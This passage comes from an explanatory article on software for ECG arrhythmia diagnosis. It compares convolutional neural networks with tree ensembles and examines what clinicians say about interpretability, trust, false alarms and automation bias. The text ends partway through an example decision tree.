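# Deep learning or tree ensembles for ECG arrhythmia diagnosis: opacity, interpretability and clinical trust

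## How software reads an ECG, and the argument for using trees

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, made through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to diagnose arrhythmias (disorders of the heart's rhythm), heart attacks and many other conditions. For decades, ECG machines have also printed a suggested diagnosis beside the trace. This computerised ECG interpretation has mostly relied on rules written by hand. The two main types of newer program learn from large collections of ECGs labelled with a diagnosis. A convolutional neural network (CNN) takes the raw signal and learns its own pattern detectors. A tree ensemble combines the answers of many decision trees, which use measurements such as the time between beats.

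CNNs and other deep networks (those with many layers) dominate the research. *Advances in machine and deep learning for ECG beat classification*, a systematic review, calls deep learning the leading approach to classifying heartbeats. But papers regularly argue for trees instead, mainly on the grounds that doctors will not trust an opaque model, one whose steps from input to output a person cannot follow. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of what an ECG shows and what each kind of program computes.

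### What an ECG shows

A standard ECG recording lasts ten seconds and has twelve leads. Each lead is a trace of the same heartbeats from a different angle, not a wire. The machine computes these traces from the voltages at ten electrodes on the limbs and chest. Leads II, III and aVF face the underside of the heart, for example, while V1 and V2 face the wall between its two lower chambers.

A normal beat leaves three marks on the trace. The P wave comes first, as the atria (the upper chambers) activate. The QRS complex, a tall narrow spike, follows when the activation reaches the ventricles, the lower chambers that do most of the pumping. The T wave comes last, as the ventricles recover. *Initial Study Using Electrocardiogram for Authentication and Identification* gives less than 0.3 millivolts for a normal P wave and as much as 2 or 3 millivolts for the QRS complex, so software finds the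 QRS complex first and works outwards. P waves are easy to lose in noise, which makes it harder to distinguish several arrhythmias that differ mainly in their P waves.

The upward peak of the QRS is the R wave, and the time from one R wave to the next is the RR interval. This interval gives the heart rate, so an RR interval of 0.8 seconds means 75 beats a minute. Three other intervals matter for diagnosis. *Precision Medicine for Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Namjouyan, Sejdić and colleagues, 2025) takes their adult limits from American cardiology guidelines.

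| Measurement | What it spans | Normal in adults | What a longer one suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR interval | Start of P wave to start of QRS | 120–200 ms | First-degree heart block (slow conduction from atria to ventricles) |
| QRS duration | Start to end of QRS | Up to 120 ms | Bundle branch block, or another delay within the ventricles |
| Corrected QT interval | Start of QRS to end of T wave, adjusted for heart rate | Under 450 ms (men), under 460 ms (women) | Higher risk of a dangerous ventricular rhythm |

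In atrial fibrillation the atria quiver instead of beating, so the P waves disappear. Impulses reach the ventricles irregularly, so the RR intervals follow no pattern. The QRS usually stays narrow because the impulses still travel through the ventricles along the normal conduction pathway.

The electrical pathway into the ventricles splits into a left and a right branch. In bundle branch block, one of them fails, and the ventricle on that side activates late because the signal has to spread through ordinary muscle. The QRS widens beyond 120 ms and changes shape, but the rhythm can stay regular.

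*Automated Differentiation of Wide QRS Complex Tachycardia* defines wide-complex tachycardia as any rhythm with a ventricular rate over 100 beats a minute and a QRS over 120 ms. Such a rhythm may start in the ventricles (ventricular tachycardia, which can kill within minutes), or it may start higher up and spread around a blocked branch (supraventricular tachycardia with aberrancy). A pacemaker can produce a similar trace. *Rhythm identification of wide complex tachycardia on electrocardiogram* (2026) describes telling these apart as still difficult and important for treatment. Rate and QRS width are enough to detect a wide-complex tachycardia, but identifying which kind it is requires the shape of the QRS in several leads and the timing of P waves that may be half buried in it. Tasks that sound alike can therefore need very different amounts of the signal.

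### Rules, raw signals and measurements

*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* (Sau and Ng, 2023) gives a typical hand-written rule: if the PR interval exceeds 200 ms, print "first degree heart block". Anyone can check this rule, but it fails whenever the measurement is wrong, for instance when the machine mistakes noise for a P wave. Sau and Ng consider the output of such programs often inaccurate and of little clinical use.

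A CNN skips the measuring. Ten seconds, twelve leads and 500 samples a second make 60,000 numbers, and all of them go in. The basic operation is a filter, a short row of weights that slides along the signal. At each position the program multiplies each weight by the sample under it and adds up the products. Take five samples with a spike in the middle (0, 1, 5, 1, 0) and a filter with the weights −1, 2, −1:

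- over 0, 1, 5: (−1 × 0) + (2 × 1) + (−1 × 5) = −3
- over 1, 5, 1: (−1 × 1) + (2 × 5) + (−1 × 1) = 8
- over 5, 1, 0: (−1 × 5) + (2 × 1) + (−1 × 0) = −3

The output is highest at the spike. On a steady slope such as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the same filter gives zero everywhere, so it responds to sharp peaks but not to gradual drift.

A real network starts with random weights and adjusts them during training, so nobody chooses them. For each ECG, the program compares the network's answer with the diagnosis on the label, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over thousands of recordings. The first layer has dozens of filters, and each usually spans all twelve leads, so a filter seven samples wide has 84 weights.

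A deep network stacks layers of filters. Between layers, it typically sets negative outputs to zero and reduces the number of samples, for example by keeping only the larger of each neighbouring pair. At 500 samples a second, a normal QRS of 100 ms fills 50 samples, far more than one narrow filter covers. Each halving of the samples doubles the time the next layer's filters span, so later layers can respond to whole waves, then beats, then the spacing of beats. Some designs add an LSTM, a component that carries information forward along the recording. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared four single networks in *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Electrocardiogram Classification* and found that this combination gave the best balance. The last layer produces a score between 0 and 1 for each diagnosis.

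CNNs are attractive because they can use patterns that no cardiologist has named. *UniCoMTE* (2025) cites a deep network that outperformed cardiology residents at detecting six abnormalities on 12-lead ECGs, with specificity over 99%. But a trained network consists of weights, often millions of them, and a doctor cannot interpret any single weight.

The measuring route keeps the old first step and replaces the hand-written rules. Gupta and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Interpretable RR Interval-Based ECG Rhythm Abnormality Detection*, offer a compact example. Their program finds the R waves, subtracts each time from the next to get the RR intervals, and reduces a recording to five features (numbers that a program computes before any classification begins). These are the mean RR interval, the heart rate, the standard deviation of the intervals, and two measures of beat-to-beat change. With M intervals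 in the recording:

- RMSSD = √[ Σ(RRᵢ₊₁ − RRᵢ)² / (M − 1) ], the typical size of the jump from one interval to the next
- pNN50 = the percentage of those jumps larger than 50 ms

Suppose one patient has RR intervals of 800, 810, 795, 805 and 800 ms, and another has 620, 910, 700, 1,040 and 580 ms. Their heart rates are almost the same, at 75 and 78 beats a minute, but their RMSSDs are 11 and 337 ms and their pNN50s are 0% and 100%. In numbers alone, atrial fibrillation looks like the second pattern.

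Papers differ widely in how many features they use. *Web‐Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF*, which covers a sign of heart failure rather than arrhythmia, uses ten ECG measurements plus age and sex. *Automated detection of arrhythmias using a novel interpretable feature set* (2025) starts with 654 features. Many of these come from Fourier and wavelet transforms, which describe a signal by its frequencies. Few cardiologists work with these transforms.

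This route depends on the measuring step. Gupta and Bhatnagar had no reference marks for the true beats in their real recordings, so they could not say how often the detector missed one. Bickmann, Plagwitz and Varghese, in *Benchmarking Approaches*, used ready-made features for PTB-XL, a public database of about 21,800 ECGs, but found them for only about 46% of the recordings. They suspect that the measuring software could not locate the QRS in the rest. If so, the gaps fall on the abnormal traces, which matter most.

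### From one tree to many

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about features. A small one for atrial fibrillation, with thresholds invented for illustration, needs three splits:

```
RMSSD above 100 ms?
├─ no  → not atrial fibrillation
└─ yes → P wave before more than half of the beats?
         ├─ yes → not atrial fibrillation
         └─ no  → pNN50 above 50%?
                  ├─ no  → not atrial fibrillation
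                  └─ yes → atrial fibrillation
```

The first question filters out regular rhythms. The second filters out irregular rhythms with visible P waves, such as the normal speeding and slowing of the heart with breathing. The third catches recordings in which noise has hidden the P waves. One early beat in an otherwise even run of twelve intervals can push RMSSD past 200 ms, but only three of the eleven differences between successive intervals exceed 50 ms, so pNN50 is only 27%.

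A learning algorithm chooses the questions by trying many features and thresholds and keeping the split that leaves the purest groups. A common measure is Gini impurity, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of class k in the group. If 20 of 100 recordings show atrial fibrillation, the impurity is 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32. If a threshold on RMSSD then separates 30 recordings that include 18 of the 20 cases, the weighted impurity of the two groups drops to about 0.18. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group.

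Single trees are unstable because changing a few training recordings can change the first split and, with it, everything below. A random forest reduces this instability by growing hundreds of different trees and taking their majority vote. Each tree trains on its own random draw from the recordings, with repeats allowed, and the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen features at each split. If each tree's output has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of T trees has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/T. Adding trees shrinks only the second term. Limiting the features at each split shrinks the first term because it makes the trees less alike, which lowers ρ.

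Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the combined errors of those before it. The updated model is Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + η·hₘ(x), where hₘ is the new tree and η is a small step size. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the new tree is trained to predict the remaining error, which is the true label minus the current probability. If the ensemble so far gives a patient with atrial fibrillation a probability of 0.3, the next tree's target for that patient is +0.7. The trees' contributions are added as log-odds. Starting from −1.39 (a 20% chance), three trees that contribute 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 bring the total to 0.51, or a probability of about 63%. Two popular versions are XGBoost, which adds a penalty for complicated trees, and LightGBM, which saves time by grouping feature values into bins before looking for splits.

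A doctor could keep the three-split tree on an index card, but not an ensemble of five hundred deep trees. The case for trees depends partly on how much of the small tree's clarity is left in the ensemble.

### How researchers score the programs

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the program does not flag. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged people who have the condition. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and is low if either is low. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen person with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

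A program can score well on some of these measures and poorly on others. Suppose a program has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 100 people in a ward of 1,000 have atrial fibrillation. It finds 90 of them and raises 45 false alarms, for a positive predictive value of 67% and an F1 of 0.77. If it screens 10,000 people of whom 100 have the condition, it still finds 90 cases but raises 495 false alarms, and its positive predictive value falls to 15%. Accuracy is misleading here, because a program that never reported atrial fibrillation would be right 99% of the time.

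### The argument for trees

The case for tree ensembles is spread over many papers, and few of them make all of it. Put together, it has six premises:

1. Clinicians withhold trust from CNNs because they cannot see the reasons for a reading.
2. With a tree ensemble they can see the reasons.
3. Explanations that a separate method adds to a CNN do not supply those reasons.
4. Tree ensembles lose little accuracy.
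5. Tree ensembles are easier to get past regulators.
6. Tree ensembles are cheaper to run.

The conclusion is that hospitals should prefer tree ensembles for diagnosing arrhythmias.

The premise about trust is common. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* says that poor interpretability is probably the most common objection to deep learning on ECGs. In *CardioForest*, Chakma, Ju and colleagues (2026) say cardiologists will stay reluctant to rely on a program without seeing its evidence, and they offer a random forest as "natively explainable". *LightGBM-Based Classification of Heart Failure Phenotypes Using Morpho-Energy Features from High-Resolution ECG* attributes the advantage of trees to their inputs, because any cardiologist knows that a long QRS means slow conduction, while an internal value of a CNN means nothing to them. Bickmann and colleagues add that a CNN's explanation can only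 be a picture of the signal, whereas a tree ensemble's can be a list of named measurements with a weight on each.

Advocates of trees differ in how much accuracy they claim. *Automated detection of arrhythmias using a novel interpretable feature set* reports performance comparable to deep learning, while Bickmann and colleagues report that their trees outperformed a CNN on the recordings that had features. Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, put a LightGBM model on a cheap microcontroller and found it about twelve times smaller and faster than a CNN. The argument about regulators relies on work from outside cardiology. *Assisting clinical practice with fuzzy probabilistic decision trees* (2023) argues that trees whose decisions a user can observe directly will be able to meet the European Union's data protection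 law and its AI Act, which was still a draft when the paper appeared.

Sau and Ng describe the opposing view that medicine does not need interpretable models. Doctors use many treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials showed that they work, and doctors' own decisions are often hard to explain too. Sau and Ng themselves think that some explanation is necessary but that it is unrealistic to demand complete understanding.

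The two premises about approval and cost could justify choosing trees even if no clinician cared about a model's reasons. The three about reasons depend on one another, because if clinicians distrust CNNs for some other cause, such as false alarms, a model that displays its reasons need not win them over. The papers also tend to conflate trust, interpretability, transparency and ease of deployment. Trust is a clinician's attitude. A model is interpretable if a person can understand it by inspecting it. Transparency concerns what users and authorities learn about the system, including its data, performance and limits. Ease of deployment depends on money, hardware and staff. A three-split tree would be interpretable but not transparent if its manufacturer kept its workings secret, and publishing a CNN's training data, error rates and known failures would make it more transparent even if nobody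 could follow how it works. Each premise therefore needs its own evidence, and the following sections test them in turn, beginning with what clinicians say they distrust.

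## What clinicians say they distrust

The first premise is that clinicians do not trust CNNs because they cannot see the reasons for a reading. That explanation is harder to test than the lack of trust itself, because most of what clinicians know of automatic ECG reading is the printed diagnosis, which usually comes from hand-written rules rather than a CNN.

### Interviews in Britain and Stockholm

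For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 British clinicians between December 2023 and April 2024, including emergency doctors, anaesthetists, cardiologists, general practitioners and junior doctors. Most distrusted the automatic ECG readings they already had. They used phrases such as "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", and some had learned in training to ignore the printout. One junior doctor recalled an ECG on which the machine had printed "STEMI", a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The doctor could not find signs of one on the trace and "was terrified".

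Most of the clinicians did not particularly want to know how a future AI algorithm reached its answer, as long as it was highly accurate. An emergency doctor said, "In clinical practice, I actually want to know less", because staff already have too much to deal with. Others said that an experienced doctor's reading also relies partly on instinct. A few did want explanations, for example to learn an algorithm's weaknesses or to reassure patients that doctors understand their machines.

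The interviewers defined explainability strictly, as a full grasp of every step from input to output. A doctor could do without that and still want to be shown which part of the trace is abnormal. The participants liked the coloured ECGs they were shown, but seemed to care much less that an explainable, rule-based algorithm had coloured them. The researchers were developing that algorithm, so they had no obvious motive to find that accuracy matters more than explanation.

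Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom (2026), in *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, got more divided answers from 12 physicians in Stockholm. One compared opaque algorithms to oracles and worried about their effect on conversations with patients. Another thought complete transparency might be unnecessary, since doctors already rely on laboratory tests such as troponin, a blood test for damage to the heart muscle, but said that doctors need to know which part of the ECG an algorithm has considered. These views are compatible, because a doctor can want to know where the evidence is without wanting the mathematics explained. A third physician would accept a bare number for CRP, a blood marker of inflammation, but wanted "more solid evidence" than an AI's suggestion of atrial fibrillation. One likely reason is that doctors can look for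 atrial fibrillation on the trace but can't check a CRP level by eye.

None of the twelve Stockholm physicians had used AI to read ECGs in practice, so they were judging a hypothetical product. The first four participants referred the other eight, and Allgårdh and colleagues acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. The British study used a convenience sample. Interviews on this scale can show what reasons doctors have, but not how common each reason is.

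Published opinion gives the premise more support. Elul, Rosenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Meeting the unmet needs of clinicians from AI systems showcased for cardiology*, drew on reviews and opinion papers by leading physicians and researchers, and described the lack of interpretability as arguably the loudest concern. They also listed three others, which are that programs do not indicate how certain their outputs are, cannot recognise a rhythm missing from their training data, and give no warning when a patient or device differs too much from that data. All three are about knowing when a program is likely to be wrong, and a manufacturer could address them without making the model interpretable.

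### The errors behind the distrust

In the interviews, clinicians were harshest about rule-based programs, even though a rule such as "PR interval over 200 ms" is about as easy to inspect as software gets. Their main complaint was that the readings were wrong. Opacity may still have contributed to their distrust, because the printout gives the diagnosis without the rule behind it, and one British participant said that current systems already seem like black boxes. But doctors' experience of these machines is no evidence that replacing a CNN with trees would win trust, unless the trees also make fewer errors.

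Automatic ECG readings often contain errors. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* found mistakes in nearly two in five automatic readings from 526 patients. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, physicians changed about 30% of 159,630 readings, although a change doesn't necessarily mean the software was wrong. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care whom the software had labelled with atrial fibrillation or flutter (a related but more regular rhythm). Of these patients, 89 had neither. Their doctors missed the mistake in 36 cases, and 12 patients took unnecessary anticoagulants, which raise the risk of bleeding.

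Some of the distrust goes too far, because a doctor who ignores the whole printout also loses the part that is usually right. Several of the Stockholm physicians found the existing software reliable at recognising normal ECGs and measuring intervals. *Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application* cites data from several settings to support trusting a "normal" reading, and identifies false positives as the main problem.

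False positives are partly a matter of arithmetic. If p is the share of people with a condition, the positive predictive value (PPV) is

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

If 1% of people have the condition, and sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, about 16% of alarms are true. A doctor new to the program has a 42% chance that the first five alarms will all be false.

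Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of alarms that are true only from 16% to 17%. For half of the alarms to be true, specificity would have to be about 99%, and higher specificity usually means missing more cases. Elul and colleagues set their network's thresholds to allow false positives in at most 1% of recordings without the rhythm being tested for. On new patients, its false-positive rate for atrial fibrillation stayed within that limit, but it detected only 56% of the recordings that showed the rhythm. At 1% prevalence, about 36% of its atrial fibrillation alarms would be true.

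This applies whether the program is a CNN, a tree ensemble or a set of rules. But the share of alarms that are correct rises with prevalence, so clinicians could come to trust the software in a cardiology clinic and distrust the same software in a screening programme, where arrhythmias are rarer.

In *Clinician Preimplementation Perspectives of a Decision-Support Tool* (Matthiesen, 2021), a team of heart-rhythm specialists in Copenhagen said they had stopped using OptiVol, an alarm that warns of fluid build-up in patients with implanted heart devices, because it raised too many false positives. Such users may be hard to win back, since earlier research summarised in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* found that trust in automated systems drops quickly after errors and often does not fully recover when performance improves.

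An explanation can make each false alarm quicker to dismiss, though it cannot reduce the number of them. If a program reports atrial fibrillation because it found no P waves, a doctor who can see P waves can dismiss the alarm in seconds.

### When accuracy and reasons compete

*Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care* surveyed 756 professionals, more than half of them cardiologists, a far bigger sample than either set of interviews. Of the cardiologists, 64% expressed high confidence in AI for treatment decisions, rising to 84% if the AI came with explanations. This sizeable increase seems to favour the premise, but nearly two thirds were already confident without explanations, and the comparison did not involve giving up any accuracy to get them. The respondents' leading concerns were algorithmic bias and data privacy.

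An earlier survey of 170 physicians has the same limitation. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 88% of them preferred explainable AI, but nobody asked what they would give up for it. In that paper's own experiment, two citizens' juries in Britain chose between accuracy and explainability. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that between 86% and 92% of jurors preferred the more accurate system for health care, but that jurors leaned towards explanation in areas such as criminal justice.

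A Danish experiment seems to contradict the juries. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, members of the public chose between hypothetical systems that differed in six ways. Whether a physician remained responsible accounted for 46.8% of the weight in their choices, explanation for 27.3% and performance for 6.6%. But an attribute's weight in such an experiment depends on the range of levels offered, and none of the systems performed worse than a physician. People may care little about accuracy beyond a physician's and still refuse a less accurate system.

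These are the public's preferences, and doctors' may differ. *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022) reports a choice experiment with German radiologists, but the hypothetical tools varied in provider, application, effect on quality, time saved and price, and explanation was not among the attributes. None of these experiments asked cardiologists how many missed arrhythmias they would accept in exchange for explanations, a trade that choosing tree ensembles may require.

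### Doctors with explainable tools in front of them

In *An Explainable AI Application (AF’fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients*, She, Siriaraya and colleagues (2025) worked with 23 physicians in Kyoto on a program that estimates the risk of atrial fibrillation returning after catheter ablation. Ablation scars small areas of heart tissue to stop the arrhythmia. Their early prototype used a CNN and highlighted the parts of the ECG that had influenced its prediction. The highlights could account for the prediction but did not help doctors interpret the ECG. The team therefore switched to seven yes-or-no items that cardiologists already use, such as whether the longest P wave exceeds 125 ms, and showed how much each one contributed to the prediction. One cardiologist said the prediction would be rather meaningless without them.

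The Kyoto study is good evidence that doctors can prefer named features to highlighted traces. The British clinicians liked coloured ECGs, but the example in their interviews showed a long QT interval, which is visible once someone points to it. The Kyoto program, by contrast, was predicting a future event.

She and her colleagues started the project after clinical partners resisted an earlier prediction model. The team attributes that resistance to opacity, but the model was a Cox regression, a fairly simple statistical model based on measured features. The final version of the Kyoto program also uses it. The model has a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 58%. About 13% of the patients in its training data developed atrial fibrillation, and at that rate fewer than one in four of its high-risk flags would be right, which gave the partners a reason to hesitate whether or not they could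 see how the model worked.

Seven cardiologists tried the final version of the program. The researchers withheld its performance figures to avoid biasing them, and the cardiologists still rated the reliability of its information at 3.38 out of 5. The researchers take this as a sign that explanations encourage adoption. The rating is also a little worrying, because the cardiologists could not know how often the program was right. It is not much above the midpoint of 3, however, and the program's dependability score on another questionnaire was neutral. Some participants also treated the features as things to fix, as if shortening the P wave would lower the risk, when the model had found only an association between them.

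Matthiesen's study in Copenhagen used a random forest, a type of tree ensemble, to predict dangerous ventricular rhythms within 30 days in patients with implanted defibrillators. The tool gave the risk as a percentage and listed up to five features that raised it and up to five that lowered it. Seven specialists read five past cases, first without the tool and then with it. In 34 of 35 readings, they kept their original decision. In 21 they agreed that the list had supported it, and several found the list more convincing than the percentage. The list also let one specialist notice, as a percentage alone would not have, that the prediction rested on misleading data because someone had recently reprogrammed the patient's device to sense everything.

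The specialists still wanted published validation, a randomised trial and time to try the tool out. One expected to read the details carefully for two months and to look only at the output from the third month on. Matthiesen concludes that trust is likely to come from use in practice. The predictions were correct in all five cases, so the study cannot show whether the reasons would have helped anyone catch a wrong prediction.

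### Trust, reliance and warranted trust

Increasing clinicians' trust is not always good, because trust in a poor program is dangerous. Reliance, unlike trust, is something a clinician does, such as accepting a reading without checking it. Trust is warranted when the program is right often enough, in patients like the one at hand, to justify acting on its answer. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* discusses a review that likewise calls for appropriate trust rather than as much trust as possible. In practice, this can be tested by checking whether clinicians accept correct readings and reject wrong ones.

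Novotny, Bond and colleagues, in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, ran this test on 30 hospital doctors in specialist training, half of them in cardiology. Each doctor read the same 100 ECGs three times, with four weeks between rounds. One round had no computer diagnosis. Another had a single diagnosis for each ECG, which the researchers had made wrong in half of the cases. The last offered four diagnoses, one of them correct. This is how often the doctors agreed with a single diagnosis:

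| Computer diagnosis | Cardiology trainees | Other trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Wrong | 30.7% | 42.3% |

The gap between the two groups on wrong diagnoses was not statistically significant. *Automation bias in medicine* (2018), which appears to analyse the same 9,000 readings, reports that a wrong diagnosis cut accuracy by 43% among the cardiology trainees and 59% among the others. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence that it is wrong. Offering four diagnoses improved accuracy over offering none, but this round always came last, so practice may have helped. A real program's suggestions may also all be wrong.

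Clinicians can be influenced by the printout even when they say they ignore it. The doctors in the study had no patient histories, and the software they used was wrong exactly half the time, unlike real software. But the Swedish figures come from ordinary practice and also suggest this influence, since doctors left 40% of the false diagnoses uncorrected.

Experience gives readers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system before they saw any wrong ones.

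Advocates of trees hope that explanations will help clinicians reject wrong answers in particular. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of qualitative studies, found that people consider explanations especially important when the AI disagrees with the clinician. The experimental results are mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites a study in which clinicians who saw explanations were better at agreeing with correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* reports an experiment in which AI advice strongly influenced doctors' prescriptions, and adding an explanation did not increase that influence. The influence doctors attributed to the explanations did not correlate with the actual influence, which is a reason to be cautious about every interview in this section,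 including those in which doctors said they could do without explanations.

Written explanations can also cause severe over-reliance on a model's advice, as *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found in a simulated decision-support task with clinical experts. They could be useful when combined with saliency maps, which colour the parts of the input that influenced the model. The most important factor was whether the explanation was sound when the advice was correct and flawed when the advice was wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can create.

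The effort of checking explanations may explain the mixed results. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they were simpler than the task, but not when they were just as complex. Applied to ECGs, this favours features that are easy to check, but tree ensembles also use features that are not. A doctor can quickly check "QRS duration 160 ms" against the grid on the ECG paper, and so discover that the software measured noise. Checking a wavelet coefficient would take longer than reading the ECG from scratch, so a doctor would have to trust it without checking.

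### Liability, skills and time

Doctors may want reasons even from a fully trustworthy program, because they have to answer for the result. One Stockholm physician thought AI readings should arrive like laboratory results, and whoever signs them should be responsible if the diagnosis is wrong. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* suggests this accountability may help explain why physicians value explanations more than the jurors did. When an arrhythmia is visible on the trace, the doctor can defend the diagnosis by pointing to the ECG, whichever program was used. The model's reasons matter more for predictions like the one in Kyoto, where the trace alone is not enough to judge the prediction.

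Clinicians in both countries also feared losing their skills. One British doctor thought colleagues would become "lazy" and stop practising ECG interpretation, though others hoped highlighted traces could help teach it. An interpretable program could erode skills as much as an opaque one if doctors stopped reading ECGs themselves. None of the interviews measured whether skills had declined.

Time pressure can make explanations more or less welcome. The British emergency doctor who wanted to know less was thinking of a crowded department. In Copenhagen, the specialists normally have to click through several web pages to assess a patient's device, and the tool put much of that information in one table. They agreed in 18 of 35 readings that the tool could help them decide faster. A standard ECG already fits on one sheet of paper, so a list of features would save less searching.

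## What "interpretable" means, and whether a forest of trees qualifies

Writers on medical AI often put single decision trees and forests in one category. *Serverless on FHIR* (Eapen, Sartipi and Archer, 2020) calls both "explanatory" and describes CNNs that recognise melanoma as black boxes, but its example of an explanatory model is a single tree that distinguishes six arrhythmias using 15 features. Advocates of trees for ECGs mostly recommend ensembles, so their second premise, that clinicians can see the reasons for a reading, has to hold for hundreds of trees. Whether that premise holds depends on what "interpretable" means.

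### Three senses of the word

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that many papers call a model interpretable without defining the term. He separated three senses:

- Simulatability: a person could take the input, work through every calculation and reach the prediction in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that someone could put into words, as with a split that reads "diastolic blood pressure over 150".
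- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it will settle on a single solution.

A post-hoc explanation, such as a saliency map, differs from all of these because a separate method produces it after the model makes its prediction. Lipton suggests that people explain themselves in much the same way, since the process behind a decision may differ from the reasons a person gives for it. Such explanations do not require a simpler model, but they can be plausible and wrong.

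Later authors use Lipton's terms differently. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the three senses, so a simulatable model must also have inputs that are easy to understand. Lipton's looser definition would cover a tree with three thresholds on wavelet coefficients, which anyone could work through by hand, although few cardiologists would know what the coefficients meant. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies algorithmic transparency to the procedure that turns an input into an output, rather than to training. A CNN with published weights nearly meets that definition, because all its arithmetic is on record, but it fails Lipton's because nobody can guarantee beforehand that training will work on a new problem.

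According to Elul and colleagues, clinicians mainly want a model's output to be justified by medical knowledge they already have. A tree could be interpretable in all of Lipton's senses without meeting this requirement, because it could rely on a threshold that no cardiologist would defend.

### Complexity and secrecy

A program can also be opaque because its owner keeps it secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated to understand from those that are proprietary. Rudin's main example of secrecy is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. Rudin adds that a simple secret model is easy to reverse-engineer, which gives its owner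 a reason to complicate it. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) mentions another source of opacity, the user's lack of technical knowledge.

Publication would end the secrecy of a hand-written ECG program, but it would not make a CNN's weights meaningful. The table applies Lipton's senses of "interpretable" to five kinds of program.

| Program | Can a person work through it? | Do its parts have a meaning? | Do people understand how it came about? |
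|---|---|---|---|
| Published rule: "a heart rate below 60 is bradycardia" | Yes, one comparison | Yes | Yes, experts wrote it |
| One shallow tree with clinical features | Yes, a few comparisons | Yes | Mostly: each split was the best available at that step |
| Forest of 1,000 trees, up to 20 splits deep | No, up to 20,000 comparisons | Each split does, if its feature does | Mostly, though chance affects every tree |
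| CNN | No, millions of multiplications | The input voltages do, the weights do not | Each training step, but not why the result works |
| Proprietary rule-based program | Only its owner can | Only its owner can tell | Only its owner knows |

A person making one comparison a second would need five and a half hours to get one diagnosis from the forest. If the first layer of a CNN applies 64 filters of 84 weights each at 5,000 points in time, that layer alone requires about 27 million multiplications, or ten months of work at the same pace. The forest is far simpler than the CNN, but no doctor would work through either by hand.

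Lipton also distinguishes the size of a whole model from the length of the calculation for one case. A single tree 20 splits deep could have more than a million endpoints, yet each patient passes through at most 20 splits. A doctor could therefore read the reasons for one diagnosis without understanding the whole tree. With a forest, even the calculation for one patient is too long to follow. Lipton concludes that deep trees and unwieldy rule lists can be less transparent than compact neural networks. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) addresses this problem by limiting the depth of its decision trees.

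### A tree that a cardiologist can read

Rieg, Frick and colleagues (2020), in *Demonstration of the potential of white-box machine learning approaches to gain insights*, grew a small decision tree from ten-second, 12-lead ECGs of 10,646 patients, 83% of whom had an arrhythmia. They merged 11 rhythms into four groups: atrial fibrillation or flutter, tachycardias (fast rhythms), sinus bradycardia (a slow rhythm that starts in the normal place) and sinus rhythm (the normal rhythm). They then ran C5.0, a standard tree-growing algorithm, on 24 features. To keep the tree readable, they allowed a split only where it had at least 40 cases.

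The finished tree has 11 splits and uses five features. These are the ventricular rate, the atrial rate, the patient's age, the gap between the longest and shortest RR intervals, and the RR variation, which is the standard deviation of the RR intervals divided by their mean. Without its last four splits, it looks like this:

```
Ventricular rate below about 59?
├─ yes → atrial rate also below about 59?
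│        ├─ yes → sinus bradycardia
│        └─ no  → atrial fibrillation or flutter
└─ no  → ventricular rate above about 100?
         ├─ yes → RR variation above 12.6%?
         │        ├─ no  → tachycardia
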